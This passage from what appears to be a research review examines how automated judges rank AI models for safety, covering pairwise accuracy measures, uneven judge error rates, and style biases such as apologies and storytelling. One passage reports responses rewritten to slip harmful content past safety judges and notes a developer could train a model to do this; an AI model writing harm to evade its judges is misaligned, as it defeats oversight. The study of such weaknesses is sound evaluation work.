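| Ash safer than Dogwood | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | | | 0.74 | | 0.96 |
| Plain accuracy | | | 0.50 | | 1.00 |

The strict judge leads by 50 points under plain accuracy and by about 22 under the soft version. The smaller lead is fairer, because the whole difference between the judges comes from one pair that the human labels barely separate. Under the soft version, the strict judge loses a little credit on a pair it orders correctly, because it is less sure of the order than the humans are. A judge can also lose credit for being too sure. If the humans find two models indistinguishable, a judge that confidently prefers either one gets only about half credit.

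A judge that is better than its human labellers will lose credit for detecting a real difference that the human labels are too few or too noisy to show. The score expected by chance also depends on how clearly the human labels separate the models. A judge whose verdicts are pure noise has p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its expected credit is 0.5 on a pair that humans separate confidently but 0.75 on a pair that they cannot separate at all. A soft score of 0.75 is therefore poor for a group of near-equal models but respectable for a group of very different ones.

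Thompson and colleagues compared the soft and plain versions on six sets of translation data from 2022 and 2023. When they removed translation systems at random, the soft version's ranking of metrics changed less on all six sets. When they varied the number of sentences, the soft version gave narrower confidence intervals for the two leading metrics they examined. The true ranking of metrics is unknown, so they assumed that a measure is better if it depends less on which systems and how many sentences are included. This assumption is reasonable for random error, but a stable measure can still be consistently wrong.

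Plain accuracy also creates artificial ties between metrics. The English–German data for 2022 has 14 translation systems and therefore 91 pairs, so only 92 scores are possible. The 21 metrics all scored between 0.626 and 0.813 and shared 11 distinct scores, with five metrics tied on one value. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different score. It also found statistically significant differences between 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics, compared with 108 under plain accuracy. Across the six sets, the average increase was 31%. Small safety studies have even fewer possible scores. With six models and no ties, only eight scores are above chance, from 8/15 to 15/15, so among any nine judges that beat chance, at least two must tie.

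The translation competition still used the soft version in 2025. Lavie and colleagues recalculated that year's results with plain accuracy and found that no entrant's score changed by more than 0.033. But the soft version sorted the entrants into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for plain accuracy. WMT (2026) announced in advance that the 2026 competition would include an evaluation of whole systems, but did not name the measure. According to *Hy-MT3*, which tests Tencent's own judge on the 2026 data, the official measure was again soft pairwise accuracy, averaged with a statistic for single translations. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, also a competition, uses soft pairwise accuracy too.

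### Close pairs and distant pairs

Soft pairwise accuracy reduces the influence of close pairs because their labels are uncertain. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue more broadly in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that close pairs dominate common checks for comparing judges, although errors on these pairs do the least damage to the ranking.

The argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If two items have strengths of 1.1 and 1, the stronger wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is unsurprising. With strengths of 20 and 1, the stronger wins 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence of a mistake. Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths, which is about 0.1 for the close pair and 3.0 for the distant pair. A reversal therefore counts about 30 times as much in the distant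 pair. Random reversals on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs tend to push an item consistently in one direction.

A check that counts every verdict equally does not show whether a judge's disagreements fall on close or distant pairs. Brocai and Becker demonstrate why this matters with simulated judges that all agree with simulated human choices on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differ only in where they disagree, with some spreading their disagreements evenly and others concentrating them on distant pairs. Agreement with the true ranking falls sharply as the disagreements move to distant pairs, even though the judges then agree with the humans more often on close pairs. The effect remains when the simulated humans always choose the better item. It shrinks when overall agreement is higher, because all the judges then come close to a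 perfect ranking.

Brocai and Becker then tested six real judges, all fairly small models, on two collections of 200 texts. One contains reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contains graded student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its consistency was how often it chose the same text both times. Brocai and Becker correlated this consistency with how well the judge's final ranking matched the human one.

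| Consistency on | Correlation with ranking quality |
|---|---|
| The quarter of pairs furthest apart | 0.897 |
| All pairs | 0.559 |
| The quarter of pairs closest together | 0.245 |

Only the correlation for distant pairs was statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B did badly as a judge on the overall check but still produced a usable ranking. On the reading passages, it chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and for 9% of the closest ones. When its choice changed, it had picked whichever text came first, so the two results cancelled out and the pair counted as a tie. It was consistent on 46% of the most distant pairs, which was enough for its ranking to correlate at 0.676 with the human one. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.691.

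The correlations are based on only 12 data points, from six judges on two collections of texts. A measured correlation of 0.245 is therefore compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7, and the range is even wider because the same judges appear twice. The finding that distant-pair consistency matters is fairly secure, but the evidence that close-pair consistency doesn't matter is much weaker. The judges ranked individual educational texts rather than ranking models by averaging over many responses from each, and the findings have not been tested on safety judges.

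People who compare leading models might object that close pairs are the ones they need help with. Few buyers need a judge to distinguish a model that refuses nearly every request for a weapon from one that refuses none. Brocai and Becker partly agree, saying that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when leaderboards compare models of similar quality. A small gap can also have large consequences. If one model gives harmful responses to 1.0% of dangerous requests and another to 1.5%, choosing the wrong one adds 50,000 harmful responses for every ten million such requests.

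The objection is right about what buyers need, but a test set may not contain enough information to provide it. To order those two models correctly 95% of the time, a tester needs about 2,700 labelled responses from each. A few dozen from each would be enough if the rates were 1% and 10%. A reference built from 400 prompts would put the close pair in the wrong order about 26% of the time. If the reference and the judge used different prompts, even a judge that knew the true order would appear wrong on that pair about as often, so ranking judges on such pairs mostly measures luck.

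It therefore makes sense to report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs. Errors on distant pairs are a good reason to reject a judge, and they are easy to find. The tester can then use accuracy on close pairs to choose among the remaining judges, once there are enough labels to know the right order. Brocai and Becker also recommend measures that take the gap into account but do not endorse a particular one.

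### How the choice of models changes the score

Pairwise ranking accuracy depends on which models are compared, so a tester can raise a judge's score by changing the group. Suppose two judges each rank six models, and one orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly (80%) while the other orders 9 correctly (60%). The tester then adds a seventh model that is so unsafe that both judges put it last, which matches the reference ranking. Both judges therefore get all six new pairs right, and their accuracies rise to 18/21 (86%) and 15/21 (71%), although neither has become better at ordering the original six models. The difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 14.

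Adding one such model to a group of n multiplies every judge's error rate by (n − 1)/(n + 1). Soft pairwise accuracy does not correct for this, because the p-values for the new pairs are all close to 0 or 1 and agree with the human ones. A judge that guesses the order of the original six models at random, but ranks the seventh correctly against each of them, would average 64%.

Zhang's models already include one of this kind, DeepSeek V3. Without it, the prompt "atomic, neutral, v2" would score 9/10 (90%) instead of 14/15 (93%).

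Adding an obvious case doesn't change the order of the judges, but other changes to the group can. In the 2025 translation results, BLEU scored 0.770 and the neural metric COMET-22 scored 0.709. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the scores on a selected group of translation systems, as part of an analysis of systems tuned to do well on metrics. BLEU's score barely changed, at 0.769, but COMET-22's rose to 0.770, eliminating BLEU's six-point lead.

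*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) explains one way this can happen. Human annotators penalise translations for getting the meaning wrong and for reading unnaturally. If the systems in a group differ mainly in how well they convey meaning, that quality will determine most of the human ranking, and metrics sensitive to it will look best. Other metrics may look best in a group that differs mainly in fluency. The competition's systems are a small, filtered sample, and the balance between the two qualities varies by year and language.

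Shayegh and Kazemi's remedy is to give the systems unequal weights. The tester chooses how much the variation in meaning should count relative to the variation in fluency, and an algorithm finds the most even set of weights that produces that balance. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two systems' weights. Because nobody knows the true mix of systems, Shayegh and Kazemi present the balance as a choice for the tester to make openly and do not claim to remove a bias.

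Safety has many more than two dimensions, so a similar effect seems likely. If six models differ widely on copyright requests and hardly at all on weapons, the reference ordering will mostly reflect how they handle copyright, and a judge that is inaccurate on weapons could still rank all 15 pairs correctly.

Scores from different groups are not comparable either. The metric chrF counts the short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Its soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.789 in 2025 to 0.890 in 2026, even though the formula stayed the same. The translation systems, the languages, the way annotators gave their scores and the way the organisers produced the reference translations had all changed.

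A simple way to check this dependence is to leave out each model in turn and recalculate the score. Leaving out either Kimi or Sonnet, the two models that the prompt "atomic, neutral, v2" puts in the wrong order, raises that prompt's score to 100%, while leaving out any one of the other four lowers it to 90%.

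## When a judge's errors change the order of models

Adding prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes can change the order of the target models if they affect some models more than others.

### From true rates to measured rates

Suppose a target model gives harmful responses at a true rate r. The judge catches a share s of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Its flags then consist of the harms it caught, s·r, and the false alarms, f·(1 − r), so the measured rate is

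m = s·r + f·(1 − r) = f + (s − f)·r

If s and f are the same for every model, the measured rate is a linear function of the true rate, with intercept f and slope s − f. If s is larger than f, a model with a higher true rate also has a higher measured rate, and the judge will order every pair correctly given enough prompts. If s equals f, every model has the same measured rate. If s is smaller than f, the ranking is reversed.

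When s and f differ between models, a judge may not rank the models in their true order. The table shows five judges assessing two models, Elm (true rate 10%) and Fir (true rate 8%).

| Judge | Elm measured | Fir measured | Order | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 10.0% | 8.0% | Correct | 100% |
| Catches 60% of harms and wrongly flags 20% of harmless responses, for both models | 24.0% | 23.2% | Correct | 78% |
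| Catches 60% of Elm's harms and 95% of Fir's, with no false alarms | 6.0% | 7.6% | Reversed | 98% |
| Catches 90% of both models' harms, but wrongly flags 1% of Elm's harmless responses and 4% of Fir's | 9.9% | 10.9% | Reversed | 97% |
| Catches 95% of Elm's harms and 60% of Fir's, with no false alarms | 9.5% | 4.8% | Correct | 98% |

The second judge ranks the models correctly even though more than a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. The third reverses their order despite getting 98% of its verdicts right. The fifth judge's errors are as uneven as the third's, but they happen to exaggerate the true difference between the models.

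Since Elm is the less safe model, the order flips when

f(Elm) + [s(Elm) − f(Elm)]·r(Elm) < f(Fir) + [s(Fir) − f(Fir)]·r(Fir)

Without false alarms, this condition reduces to s(Elm)/s(Fir) < r(Fir)/r(Elm). The ratio on the right is 0.8, so a judge that catches 95% of Fir's harms reverses the order only if it catches fewer than 76% of Elm's. If the true rates were 30% for Elm and 5% for Fir, it would have to catch fewer than 16% of Elm's. Uneven errors are therefore much more likely to reverse the order of two models when their true rates are close than when they are far apart.

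A much smaller difference in false-alarm rates is enough to reverse the order, because most responses from a reasonably safe model are harmless. A judge that catches 90% of both models' harmful responses and never flags a harmless response from Elm will reverse the order if it wrongly flags 2% of Fir's harmless responses. When about 1% of each model's responses are harmful, a one-point difference in false-alarm rates shifts the comparison about as much as a 99-point difference in the share of harmful responses caught.

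More prompts help the second judge in the table but make the third more likely to get the order wrong. The second judge's errors fall evenly on both models, which shrinks the measured gap between them and adds noise, so it needs about 14 times as many prompts as a perfect judge to order Elm and Fir with the same reliability. With 1,600 prompts per model, it would still get the order wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 2% for the perfect judge. The third judge's chance of getting the order wrong rises from about 67% with 100 prompts to 82% with 400 and 96% with 1,600. The confidence interval around the difference also narrows, so the wrong ranking looks better supported.

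Equal error rates are enough to preserve the order of the models, but they aren't necessary. The strict judge in the invented example wrongly flagged 20 responses from each of the four models, which is 21% of Ash's harmless responses and 30% of Dogwood's. The order stayed the same because the higher rate counted against Dogwood, the least safe model.

### Why error rates differ between models

A judge's error rates can differ between models even when the models' names are hidden. The share s is an average over all of a model's harmful responses, and models produce different mixtures of them. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant harms, such as numbered instructions, and 40% of subtle ones, such as slanted summaries of medical evidence. If all of Fir's harmful responses are blatant, s is 95% for Fir. If about 64% of Elm's are subtle, s is 60% for Elm, and the judge produces the reversal in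 the third row of the table.

The same applies to anything that affects the judge's verdicts and varies between target models, including tone, length, formatting and language. Some judges also favour responses from their own model family.

Simulations that add errors at random miss this problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark whose harmful requests are tied to particular countries, tested its rankings by randomly flipping the judge's labels at rates based on how often the judge had disagreed with people. Across 1,000 such simulations, including some with higher error rates, the new rankings' average correlation with the original was between 0.933 and 0.975. The formula predicts this for errors that affect all models alike. *XL-SafetyBench* presents the result as evidence of robustness to random errors and says that it does not rule out systematic bias.

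### Rankings that survive poor verdicts

Outside safety, several studies have found that judges can rank models well even when their individual verdicts are poor. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen automated judges on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which human markers rarely disagree. One judge, "contains", is a rule that accepts any response containing a listed correct answer. Its agreement with human markers was only 0.64 on Scott's pi, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while human markers reached 0.96 against their own majority vote. Yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, a small language model, scored 0.66 for verdicts and 0.98 for the ranking.

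Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a strict teacher who gives every student a lower mark than they deserve but still ranks the class correctly. Gemma 2B, another judge they tested, was less consistent. It scored some models higher than the human markers did and others lower, which can put models in the wrong order.

Gera and colleagues measured the two patterns separately across 48 judges and 63 systems. They call a judge decisive if it exaggerates the gaps between strong and weak systems. For instance, when human voters preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Exaggerating every gap doesn't change the order, and it can help when there are few responses, because a wider gap is easier to distinguish from noise. The human votes may also understate the gaps, since they come from many people with different tastes.

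Bias towards particular systems is more harmful. Gera and colleagues define it as the average difference between a system's win rate under the judge and its win rate among human voters, after allowing for the judge's decisiveness. A judge's overall bias is the standard deviation of these differences across systems, so it is high for a judge that favours a few systems and marks down others. Most judges strongly favoured the model Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They tended to rank GPT-4-0613 lower than humans did, with a median rank of 38th compared with 27th in the human ranking.

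Across the judges, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with bias. The two traits were almost unrelated to each other, so together they account for a little over half of the variation in ranking quality. The correlation with bias is partly a result of the method, because Gera and colleagues measured both bias and ranking quality against the same human votes. A judge whose win rates depart unevenly from those votes will usually rank the systems differently too. The votes also concerned different prompts from the ones the judges saw, which could explain some of the apparent bias.

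*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) compares a judge's ordering of models with a firmer reference, each model's accuracy on questions with known answers. The questions came from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. The judge saw two models' answers to a question, without the correct answer, and chose the one it was more confident was right. Remeli and Hardt then fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to these choices to rank the models. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, and the judge ordered between 91% and 94% of the pairs of models correctly.

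The exception was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Although gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of them correctly, it ordered about 80% of model pairs correctly when it judged by choosing between the models' answers. That share fell to about 62% when Remeli and Hardt had the same judge mark each answer separately as right or wrong.

Remeli and Hardt made the task somewhat easier by removing models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, restoring the removed models increased the total from 27 to 41 and lowered Kendall's tau only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82. The more important limit is that every question had a correct answer, and Remeli and Hardt leave it open whether the result extends to open-ended tasks. Judging whether a response is harmful often requires an opinion about context and degree.

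### Errors that help a ranking by luck

Nearly 58% of the comparisons in Remeli and Hardt's study paired two right answers or two wrong ones, so correctness could not decide them. Using only these comparisons lowered tau from 0.80 to 0.68, still far better than guessing. The judges were responding to other cues, including what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model finishes its answer and then keeps repeating itself.

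To test whether echo affected its verdicts, OpenAI's o3 was asked to judge pairs of answers again after repeated text was added to one answer in each pair. When both answers were right or both wrong, adding echo to the first answer cut the chance that o3 chose it from 65% to 29%. Adding echo to the second answer raised the first answer's chance to 81%. When only one answer was right, echo had no detectable effect. A preference against echo is strictly speaking a bias, but less accurate models echoed more often, so the bias pushed the ranking toward the models' true order of accuracy.

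Two other judges show how much a ranking can depend on this kind of luck. Remeli and Hardt asked phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it to mark SimpleQA answers individually. The judges' own accuracies on these questions were only 4.5% and 9.6%. Phi-4's ranking had a tau of −0.48 with the true ranking, so it put about three-quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. When a model declined to answer, phi-4 marked the response as incorrect 77% of the time. This penalised models that admitted when they did not know, whereas the true ranking counted only the questions each model had attempted.

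Gemma's ranking had a tau of 0.67, although Gemma accepted 91% of attempted answers and rejected only 294. It accepted nearly all the wrong answers, but its few rejections were mostly of answers from the less accurate models. It rejected between 7.6% and 21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models, but only 1.2% to 2.2% from the three most accurate ones. A tester who saw only the ranking could not tell that it had succeeded for this reason, or whether Gemma would succeed again with different models.

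### Apologies and storytelling

In safety, an apology plays a similar role to echo. Models often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge that rewards apologies will often be right, but it will be wrong about a model that apologises and then answers anyway.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 judge models, using responses to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that differed only in having an apology added at the start, so the correct verdict was a tie. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the apologetic copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97% of all comparisons. Command R Plus almost always recognised the tie. Command R preferred the original, whose wins exceeded its losses by 49% of all comparisons.

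The second test was closer to a real evaluation because the judges compared responses from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to every response from one of them. The effect was much smaller because the responses now differed in other ways too. Even so, the apology raised that model's win rate by 15 percentage points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. It raised the win rate by 10 points or more with four other judges and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. A 15-point shift would change a 57% to 43% loss into a 58% to 42% win.

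Real models differ less in their use of apologies than this test assumes, so the shift between two actual models would usually be smaller. Other changes to the responses had less effect. Rewording responses to make them longer moved win rates by no more than 2 points, and adding a fabricated source lowered them by up to 8. The order of the responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points. Testers can cancel that effect by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't work for an apology because it is part of the response.

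Checking the accuracy of the judges' verdicts would not have revealed the problem. The judges matched the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily less swayed by irrelevant wording. If most safe responses in the labelled data contain an apology, a judge can match the labels by looking for apologies.

Scoring judges are sensitive to style as well. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels in at least 99% of cases. Bullet points and news style mostly made little difference to the judges, although the HarmBench judge missed 24% of the harmful responses when they were rewritten as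 news, compared with 12% originally. The table shows the results for stories.

| Judge | Harms missed, original | Harms missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges became more lenient, missing more harms and raising fewer false alarms, while LLaMA Guard became stricter. A model that tends to answer in stories would therefore be rated safer by some judges and less safe by others.

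Suppose one model writes stories and gives harmful responses 20% of the time, while another writes plainly and does so 10% of the time. With the HarmBench judge's error rates, the formula gives measured rates of 24% and 29%, so the more harmful model would rank as safer. This reversal depends on the difference in false alarms between the two styles, which is only four of the 50 harmless responses. If the judge had the original 22% false-alarm rate for both styles, the measured rates would be 30% and 29%, and the order would be correct. The calculation illustrates the mechanism, but 50 responses of each kind are too few to predict the size of the effect for real models.

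Eiras and colleagues also altered responses to mislead the judges while keeping the harmful content. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, missed one harmful response in 50 before the changes and all 50 after them. Ordinary models do not write this way, but a developer who knew which judge a benchmark used would have a reason to train a model to write harmful responses that the judge misses.

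### What disagreement between judges can prove

A much larger comparison used no human labels. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran ten kinds of attack on 25 models and gave all 5.27 million responses to two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's judge. StrongREJECT has a stricter definition of a successful attack and consistently produced lower attack success rates. The gap between the judges varied by model and reached 24%. Large differences appeared even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

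Beyer and colleagues treat these discrepancies as evidence of bias towards particular models. The discrepancies suggest such bias but don't prove it, because the gap between two judges can vary even when each judge has the same error rates on every model. For example, a judge that catches every harm and one that catches 70% will both rank every model correctly if neither raises false alarms, but their scores will differ by 3 points on a model with a true harm rate of 10% and by 24 points on a model with a true rate of 80%.

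The formula implies a stricter test, which compares two judges that use the same definition of harm. If a judge's error rates are the same for all models, its measured rates are a linear function of the true rates. If this holds for both judges, plotting one judge's measured rates against the other's must give a straight line, apart from sampling noise. Points far from the line show that at least one judge's error rates depend on the model, but the plot doesn't identify which judge.

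Zhang's data fail this test. Under the prompt "atomic, identity, v2", the harmful-response rates were 3.2% for GPT-4.1 and 3.9% for Kimi K2.5. Under "holistic, neutral, v3", with the same responses and the same definition of harm, they were 5.2% and 17.5%. The difference between these two models grew from 0.7 points to 12.3, while the difference between Kimi and DeepSeek V3 only about doubled, from 9.4 points to 20. No straight line fits all three models, so at least one of the prompts must have produced uneven errors.

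These two prompts still agree on the order of all 15 pairs, because most of the changes widened existing gaps. Uneven errors are necessary for a lasting reversal but do not guarantee one. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3, two judges ordered the models differently on identical responses. Unless this happened by chance, at least one judge must have treated the two models unevenly or applied a different definition of harm.

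Some tests turn small differences between models' false alarm rates into large ones. Many attacks try a request repeatedly and count as successful if the judge flags any response. Suppose two models never give a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's. After 100 independent tries per request, the measured attack success rates would be 39% and 63%. Beyer and colleagues recommend allowing for false alarms when assessing such attacks and checking the flagged responses by hand.

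### Error rates for individual models

Direct evidence of uneven errors requires human labels for more than one model. Beyer and colleagues found a small example in a comparison that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, which used the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. They read from the published chart that automated judging rated 87.5% of responses safe for OpenAI's o1 and 78.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human checking gave 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38).

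The order did not change, but the automated judging made Claude look 11.1 points less safe than it was, compared with 4.5 points for o1. If the judging caught every harmful response, it must have wrongly flagged about 12% of Claude's safe responses and 5% of o1's. At those error rates, o1 would still have looked safer than Claude even if as many as 17% of o1's responses had been harmful, compared with 10% of Claude's.

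Published error rates usually combine all the target models, which hides differences in the judge's error rates between models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated evaluator missed 16.4% of harms and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless responses. The paper warns that these errors may vary between systems, in which case they would not cancel out in a comparison.

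The published false-alarm rate, 37.9% of harmless responses, cannot hold even for the benchmark as a whole. In the formula, a judge with s larger than f never gives a model a measured rate below f, because it would flag that share of responses even from a perfectly safe model. The average measured rate would therefore have to be at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without it. The evaluator must have a lower false-alarm rate on the benchmark's responses than on the ones used to calculate the published rate. If f can change this much between two sets of responses, it could also change between two target models.

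Three of the eight models in the benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, appeared safer under attack than when they received the same requests unaltered. Maple and colleagues list evaluator errors as one possible cause. They also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, or refused them because they recognised the form of an attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most human labels of these safety studies and reports results separately for four target models. When the models received harmful requests without any attack, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 58% of the responses from Gemma-27B, but only 45% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The samples contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so accuracy is the average of s and 1 − f. This puts s 16 points above f for Gemma and 10 points below f for Llama. In the Llama sample,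 the judge therefore flagged harmless responses more often than harmful ones.

These values need not hold for the whole benchmark, because the labelled set contains only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged. Of its 6,642 responses, human labellers considered only 1,437 harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints the percentages of harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

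Comparing target models is more informative than the accuracies themselves because the same filter applied to all four models, but StrongREJECT's judge may have let through harder cases from Llama than from Gemma. The balanced samples also average only about 140 responses per combination of model and attack, so a 13-point difference is about two standard errors. The paper also picked this example from many possible ones. More broadly, judges' accuracy depended on the combination of target model and attack, and responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

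False alarms also changed an order in that study, but of attacks rather than models. On one target model, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusted for the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. This adjustment accounts for false alarms but not missed harms, because nobody had labelled the responses that the first judge did not flag.

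Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand whenever someone introduces a new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a high false-alarm rate, but too few to estimate the rate of missed harms precisely when harm is rare. A random sample of 100 responses from a model with a true rate of 10% contains about ten harmful ones. If the judge catches six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from 26% to 88%, which is too wide to tell whether the judge misses a larger share of this model's harmful responses than of another's. Narrowing the interval requires labelling many more of the responses that the judge passed, nearly all of which will be harmless.

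## Why the best-ranking judge is not ground truth

Because human labels are expensive, a tester may collect them once, find the judge that agrees with them best, and rely on that judge from then on. Suppose she has people label the responses of six models, tries 20 judges, and picks one that orders 14 of the 15 pairs as the labellers did. She then uses that judge alone to rank ten new models and publishes the result as a safety ranking. When a cheaper judge comes out, she tests it by how often it agrees with the first one. She is now using the first judge's ordering as the reference, though she chose that judge for its agreement with the labellers' ordering.

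### Two published cases

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested which of 22 models makes the best anchor, a fixed model that every target model is compared with. Using an anchor is a common way to reduce the number of verdicts needed. They had each of five judges compare every pair of the 22 models on 750 prompts, or 173,250 comparisons per judge, and called the resulting ranking "gold". They then scored each anchor by how closely its ranking matched the gold one. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the anchor-based rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.901 with the gold ranking, an accuracy of about 95%. Against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, the same rankings averaged only 0.480, or 74%.

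The first figure measures how much a tester loses by taking the shortcut. The judge's exhaustive comparison is the right reference for that loss, because the shortcut is meant to approximate it. But it can't reliably show whether the ranking is correct, since a judge biased towards one model would rank that model too high in both the shortcut and the exhaustive comparison. Part of the drop to 74% comes from Arena's users voting on their own prompts rather than from errors by the judge.

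The choice of reference also changes which anchors score well. Qwen3 235B comes 20th of the 22 anchors when the reference is the judge's own ranking, and second when it is the human ranking. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.34, which falls to 0.08 without o3, the worst anchor on both. The "gold" ranking therefore identified the worst anchor reliably but poorly predicted how the others would compare against human votes.

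In the other case, a judge replaces people directly. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, launched AutoEval in July 2026 to rate new models before enough users have voted on them. AutoEval uses a reward model, trained on millions of users' votes, to score each response. Arena reports that the reward model predicts users' votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. The new model answers prompts from real users, the reward model scores each answer against another model's answer, and the result enters the ranking in place of a human vote.

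Both cases concern the general quality of answers, but a safety team could use a harm classifier in the same way.

### Why a better judge can score lower

A judge used as the reference scores 100% because it is compared with itself. Any other judge loses credit for each pair it orders correctly where the reference is wrong. Suppose the reference orders 13 of 15 pairs correctly. A judge that orders all 15 correctly scores 13/15, while a judge that repeats the reference's two mistakes and adds one of its own scores 14/15 with only 12 pairs correct.

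Pairwise ranking accuracy is also symmetric: two rankings agree on the same number of pairs whichever one is the reference. In the study by Han and Kim, the human voters would score 34/36 if Claude Haiku 4.5 were the reference and 21/36 if GPT-6 Luna were. We therefore can't tell from the score which ranking is wrong.

The size of the penalty is easy to calculate when the two judges' mistakes are independent. A pair has only two possible orders, so two judges agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If the reference is right on 85% of pairs and an independent judge is right on 95%, the expected agreement is

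0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

The better judge scores 81.5%, while a copy of the reference scores 100%.

Real judges' mistakes often overlap. A more general formula covers any two rankings without ties:

score = 1 − judge's error rate − reference's error rate + 2 × share of pairs that both get wrong

The table applies it to six judges, using the same reference that is right on 85% of pairs.

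| Judge | Pairs in the true order | Pairs that both get wrong | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the reference | 95% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| Shares all its errors with the reference | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Errs independently of the reference | 85% | 2.25% | 74.5% |
| Shares half its errors with the reference | 85% | 7.5% | 85% |
| Copies the reference | 85% | 15% | 100% |
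| Repeats all the reference's errors and adds more | 75% | 15% | 90% |

The last judge gets a quarter of all pairs wrong but still ranks above the independent judge that gets 95% right. A judge no more accurate than the reference also ranks above that independent judge if it shares more than 38% of its errors with the reference.

A tester who doesn't know how many errors the judge shares with the reference can only put limits on the judge's true accuracy, which can be above or below its score by as much as the reference's error rate. If the reference is right on 85% of pairs, a judge that scores 81.5% against it could have a true accuracy anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

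### How often judges make the same mistakes

Han and Kim looked for shared errors among three inexpensive judges from different companies: Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three disagreed with the human voter in 15.8% of the battles where they all picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

Some of this overlap comes from the voters. When a user votes for an answer that most readers would consider worse, every competent judge will disagree with that vote. Han and Kim therefore do not treat the result as proof that the judges share a bias. When they compared whole models, which averaged out the noise in individual votes, all three judges were wrong together on only one of the 23 pairs that the voters clearly separated.

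Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked the models better than any other judges in the study. Each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both were wrong about the same one. If Haiku had been the reference, Flash-Lite would have scored 23/23, and a tester who relied on agreement between judges would have been misled about that pair.

Arena's research team ran a larger comparison in September 2026, with 12 models judging 1,460 English-language battles. According to Han and Kim's summary, the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all 12 chose the same response, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. The judges were not necessarily wrong in the remaining cases, because voters make mistakes and have different tastes. But a new judge that sided with the 12 whenever they all agreed would score very well on those battles if graded against any one of them,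 but would predict individual votes only moderately well. A panel of judges has the same weakness if its members make the same mistakes.

### Preference for a judge's own family

Judges can also favour models from their own family. In its report on those battles, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, Arena (2026) found that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, and that most also favour closely related models. Google warns of similar bias in its guidance on auditing judges, and adds that judges can miss unsafe outputs, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

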